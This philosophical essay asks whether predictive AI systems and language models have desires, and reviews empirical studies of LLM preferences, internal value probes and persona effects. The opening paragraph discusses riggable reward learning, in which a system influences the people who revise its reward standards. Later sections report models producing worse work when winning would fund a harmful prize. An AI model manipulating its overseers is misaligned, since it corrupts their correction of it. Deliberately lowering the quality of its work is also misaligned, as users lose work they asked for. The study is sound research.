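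A language model trained on fixed scores can't gain anything this way during training, because its answers don't change the reward model. The risk arises when people revise the standards for rewarding a system in response to what it does, since the system might then influence those people. Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, developers would have to specify much more in advance, including what counts as asking a parent.

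## Where the desire lies in a system that acts by prediction

An agent that cares only about success desires an action to degree P(G given A), the probability of success given the action. But a system can compute this probability without desiring success, just as a weather forecaster can work out how likely a picnic is to go well without caring about picnics. So philosophers who agree about every probability in the chess program can still disagree about whether it wants to win, and about whether that desire would be a belief.

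### The choice of heading

A Humean can begin with a small change to the program. Engineers replace the heading that gives White as the winner with one in which White fails to win. They leave the network's weights alone, so it has lost nothing that it learned about chess. On the chess reader's figures, it now castles 0.24 / 0.50 = 48% of the time, whereas it castled 72% of the time under the old heading. The Humean argues as follows:

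1. The program has the same credences whichever heading the engineers supply.
2. Under one heading it plays as winners play, and under the other it plays as people play when they fail to win.
3. Its credences alone therefore don't move it towards either result.
4. Only the heading differs, so the heading does the work of a desire.

Schmidhuber's terminology fits this argument, since he gave the name "desire" to the input that holds the requested reward.

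An anti-Humean could deny the first step by treating the heading as something the program believes, but the heading makes more sense as a supposition. The last step is easier to attack. The engineers choose the heading, so the desire may be theirs rather than the program's. Systems trained only on successes have no heading at all. The same weights hold the aim and the knowledge, and nobody can change one while keeping the other fixed. The Humean can still point out that training on the failures would have produced a system that fails, but that comparison is between two networks that learned from different records.

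On a common account, to desire something is to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. By this test, it is also doubtful that the system has a desire at all. In the earlier example of a bad habit, it still took the worse action 92% of the time after conditioning on success. A person who behaved like this would seem to be acting mostly from habit. When developers raise the success term to the fourth power, the system takes the better action 98.5% of the time, which fits the account much better. If this is the right test, a system can come closer to desiring success without any change in what it predicts.

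### A system that conditions on what it believes good

The anti-Humean's best example is a system that fills in its own heading. Suppose a delivery system is unsure whether punctuality or the condition of the parcel matters more. On the fast road, 90% of parcels arrive on time but only 10% arrive intact. On the slow road, 60% arrive on time and 90% arrive intact. The starting policy uses each road equally often.

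The system could pick the standard it thinks more likely to be correct and condition on meeting it. Or it could condition on a single proposition G, that the trip goes well by whichever standard is correct. If it is 60% confident that punctuality matters more, P(G given the fast road) is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and P(G given the slow road) is 0.72. The two designs choose the fast road with these probabilities:

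| Confidence that punctuality matters more | Conditioning on the likelier standard | Conditioning on G |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 45% |
| 40% | 10% | 35% |

In both designs, a good argument about what matters changes what the system does without anyone having to enter a new aim. Conditioning on G also avoids the abrupt change when the system's confidence crosses 50%. It is a case of desire as conditional belief, which is consistent with Lewis's theorem.

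The Humean will answer that the builders put the desire into the rule. They could have built a twin that conditions on the trip going badly by the correct standard. With the same 60% confidence, the twin takes the fast road 60% of the time, because 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.60. The two machines have the same beliefs about facts and values but act differently.

But a rule that leads from beliefs to actions need not be a further desire. Conditionalization is a rule that leads from old beliefs to new ones, and nobody counts it as a belief. The Humean can accept this comparison but reply that a system that violates conditionalization is irrational, whereas the twin looks wicked but perfectly rational. Anti-Humeans who think that rationality requires us to pursue what we believe good will deny that the twin is rational. Gregory, who identifies desires with beliefs about reasons, could say instead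 that the twin takes badness as a reason and so doesn't share all the other machine's beliefs. Experiments on the machines can't decide between these answers, because everyone already agrees about what each machine would do.

### One set of preferences, two states of mind

Interpretationists think it is a mistake to look for a part of the system that is the desire. On their view, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well, so it doesn't matter whether the desire sits in a heading, in a rule or across all the weights. Other philosophers think more is required. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, looks for internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and reaches no firm conclusion on whether language models have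 desires.

If only the overall pattern matters, the pattern may not determine where belief ends and desire begins. Jeffrey's theory makes this precise. Hájek and Pettit note that several pairs of credences and desirabilities can represent the same agent equally well. Given one pair, P and V, we can construct others:

new P(A) = P(A) × (c × V(A) + d)

new V(A) = (a × V(A) + b) / (c × V(A) + d)

The constants must keep every credence from going negative, make the credences add up to 1, and keep better propositions ahead of worse ones, which requires that ad be greater than bc. For the chess reader, take a = 1.5, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0.5. This multiplies her credence in each possibility where White wins by 1.5 and in each of the others by 0.5:

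| | Old credence | Old desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White wins | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| White castles | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| A trivial truth | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| White does not castle | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

Both pairs put all propositions in the same order of desirability, because the change triples the odds of a White win given any of them. So we can't tell from her preferences whether she gives White a 50% or a 75% chance of winning.

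Lewis's equation can hold in one pair and fail in the other. In the old pair, the desirability of castling happens to equal the credence that White castles. In the new pair, they are 0.82 and 0.66. Choosing extreme units doesn't remove the problem. If desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, c would have to be 0 and the credences would be unique. But the desire-as-belief thesis requires limits, so it applies only to agents whose preferences don't fully determine the division between belief and desire.

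The ambiguity remains even if we watch the chess program play under both headings. On either pair, it castles 72% of the time when the heading gives White the win and 48% of the time when it doesn't. But if engineers remove the heading, the program castles 60% of the time on the old credences and 66% on the new ones. Engineers can also have it predict the result. So if we take a predictor's predictions to be its beliefs, we can get evidence about its credences that its preferences would not give us.

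### Measuring beliefs before inferring desires

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, use this kind of evidence on language models that make medical diagnoses. If a model diagnoses a disease that it considers 20% likely, it acts as if missing the disease were at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it considers the disease 50% likely, the same diagnosis implies only that a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm. The researchers therefore asked for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another. They then calculated which costs of misses, false alarms and deferred decisions best explained each model's choices, and checked how many choices those costs predicted across four medical problems:

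| Model | Costs that the model reported | Costs inferred from choices | Inferred costs, when the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5 High | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The models' choices follow a pattern that the models mostly fail to describe. When the prompt included a probability, the inferred costs also changed and the models deferred less often, so the last column doesn't show that the models had stable costs and only needed clearer beliefs.

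Yamin and colleagues tested whether costs and beliefs were separate by giving the models the correct probabilities. If they were separate, replacing a model's beliefs while keeping its costs should predict how much the correct probabilities would help. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement, which rose to 0.75 when the researchers also used the costs inferred from the new choices. Information that should have affected only belief also changed the models' apparent desires. An interpretationist can accept this as a fact about the pattern of choices, but it is awkward for a Humean who expects basic desires to stay the same when someone learns a probability.

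### Goals for every machine

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study the ambiguity without assuming that we know a system's preferences. They start with a complete description of how the system would respond to any series of inputs. They then imagine an environment that receives the system's actions, returns inputs and sometimes produces a success signal that the system can't observe. If the system's behaviour makes at least one success as likely as possible in that environment, we may interpret the system as believing it is in that environment and wanting success there.

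Every system has at least one such interpretation. We can interpret a stone, for example, as wanting something that will happen whatever it does. For any system that doesn't act at random, we can find an environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one, by supposing that any departure would make success permanently impossible. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such interpretations are often useful, and their framework doesn't rank the useful ones above the rest.

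They also prove that random behaviour is never the only best behaviour for a goal, unless the system has limits such as a poor memory. This matters for success-conditioned predictors because they choose actions by sampling. If castling 72% of the time were optimal for some goal, always castling and never castling would serve that goal equally well, so we couldn't say that the program prefers to castle. An interpretationist who wants to attribute that preference to it can treat the program as limited. Russo proved that conditioning on success gives the largest one-step improvement within a certain distance of the starting policy, so we could interpret the program as wanting to win but unable to move far from its starting policy.

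The goal affects how the attributed beliefs change over time. Suppose that a system's first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to situation X, and otherwise fails and leads to situation Y. The system can't tell X from Y. On the next step, success requires one action in X and a different one in Y. The system needs only one success, and in X it already has one, so it should always act as if it were in Y. Under the matching rule, called value-laden filtering, the system updates on its inputs and on the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet, even when it has. This assumption is the reverse of the one in the chess program's heading, which is that the game ends in success.

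We could also describe the same behaviour by attributing to the system the ordinary belief that it is probably in X, along with a goal that a second success can't advance. This interpretation avoids the strange belief but requires a more complicated goal.

### Wanting as expecting

Some theories of the brain merge desire with belief without appealing to goodness. They hold that animals try to reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what happens, either by revising the expectation or by acting to make it true. In active inference, the branch of these theories that deals with action, a person reaches for a cup because her brain predicts that her hand will be on it, and her arm moves until the prediction is correct. If this is right, wanting the cup is a kind of expecting, not a belief that having the cup would be good, so the theory wouldn't support Lewis's opponent even if every desire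 worked this way.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that such theories leave out the distinction between the most probable states of the world and the most valuable ones, which ordinary explanations of behaviour rely on. Defenders usually appeal to precision, the weight that the brain gives to a prediction compared with the evidence of the senses. A prediction with low precision gives way to evidence, as a belief should, while one with high precision persists and drives action. These roles match the two directions of fit. But *Active inference and speech motor control* sets out the objection that more weight on the prediction means less on the senses, so one prediction can't play both roles at once. Yet a person can expect one outcome while wanting another. People also correct their movements as they make them, which requires knowing where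 the hand is while it moves towards a cup.

In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) defend the predictive theory by arguing that the brain gives some predictions, which they call "first priors", priority over others. For instance, an animal might keep predicting a normal body temperature however cold it gets, while its other predictions follow the evidence. It can then register the cold and still act to warm itself. But a Humean can ask why that prediction has priority. If it has priority because the animal needs warmth, the priority itself looks like a desire.

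A builder can also avoid the conflict by using two sets of probabilities. The drone in the earlier example had a weight of 0.8 on leaving the parcel on the balcony, although it would reach the balcony only one time in ten. Gottwald and Braun distinguish models that are meant to describe how an agent reasons from those that only describe its behaviour "as if" it reasoned that way. On an as-if reading, writing a preference as a probability is a choice of notation, so the drone can aim for the balcony without expecting to reach it. The chess program can likewise give White a 50% chance of winning when it has no heading, and still choose moves on the supposition that White wins.

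### How coherent language models' choices are

Large language models choose between options even when nobody has given them a heading or a goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They swapped the order of the options to reduce bias and fitted a scale of values to the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its prizes. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would exchange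 about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The prompts in that study required an answer of A or B. *Mind the Gap* (2026) instead let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depends, and they did so in 48% to 100% of the answers about their stated preferences. This shows that a forced choice can produce a ranking even when a model would otherwise not have picked either option. It doesn't prove that the models had no preferences, because "it depends" can be a sensible reply to a moral question.

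A coherent ranking may also reflect beliefs rather than desires. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same method of paired choices to populations and radioactive half-lives as well as to jokes and moral dilemmas. A model that consistently picks the larger population has a consistent belief, but we could fit a "utility" to its answers just as well. The paper also argues that several rankings predict models' choices better than one.

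In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made choices more consequential by requiring 20 models to start the task they picked. The models chose the shorter of two versions more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a larger difference and had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles. But several models strongly favoured the option in a particular position. When those models were excluded, the correlation was −0.60 for questions. For occupational tasks it was only −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so few models.

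Nearly all the models also preferred what the study calls "leisure" questions to real questions from the website Quora. The researchers created the leisure questions by letting models write whatever they liked and then composing questions that would elicit similar texts. The preference might be a desire for such work or, as with the bad habit, it might only reflect what the models are likely to do anyway.

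### Whether the preferences move the models

A desire should affect more than answers about what one would prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests this by offering models outcomes from their own rankings as prizes. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing about the prizes.

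| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize against no stated prize | 40.5% |

The high-ranked prize made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of them, so the models had room to do better. They might have doubted that any sponsor existed, in which case they lacked a belief rather than a desire. But harmful prizes did make the work worse, so the models didn't simply ignore what would follow from winning.

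Other results are mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models persisted for different lengths of time in a task that led to a donation, depending on who would receive it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares single decisions with strategic games. Every model gave environmental outcomes a high weight in the single decisions, but its moves in the games implied a much lower weight. Models also seemed to care more about a partner's payoff in the single decisions than in the games. Perhaps some preferences affect only some kinds of behaviour, and we can't tell which kinds from a ranking fitted in one setting.

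### An internal measure of value

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for preferences inside the network. The researchers fitted values to a model's choices among thousands of tasks and found a direction in its internal activity that predicted those values. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the predictions correlated at about 0.87 with the fitted values on tasks not used to find the direction. When the researchers pushed the activity for one task along this direction and the activity for the other task the opposite way, the chance that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on the strength and sign of the push. A random direction had no effect.

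This direction also separates true statements from false ones, so an anti-Humean might hope that it represents a belief about what is good. However, the researchers measured it when the model was giving a statement as an answer or had been asked to say it. A helpful assistant prefers to say true things, so the direction may reflect that preference rather than the statement's truth.

The results for personas are harder for the anti-Humean to explain. As an assistant, Gemma scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on this measure. When a prompt gave it an evil persona, it scored harmful tasks 1.15 points above harmless ones. A separate network that only encoded the text of the conversations showed no reversal. Pushing the model along the direction also made the evil persona more evil. It seems unlikely that the prompt had persuaded the model that harm is good. The direction seems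 to follow what the current persona favours, much as the effect of "success" in a heading depends on what the engineers count as success. An anti-Humean could answer that the model is predicting the words of a character who has different beliefs about the good.

To decide between these readings, researchers would have to change a model's belief about goodness without telling it what to want. Most interventions so far have told the model what to want. Gilg and colleagues used prompts such as "you adore cheese", which raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and Yamin and colleagues told models which costs to apply. Researchers could instead give the assistant and the evil persona the same evidence that a task would help people, and check that both became more confident that doing it would be good. If the assistant then chose the task more often and the evil persona chose it less often, a Humean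 would call the difference a desire, because the same change of belief had moved them in opposite directions. An anti-Humean would have to show that the evil persona was irrational, or that it hadn't really come to believe that the task was good.
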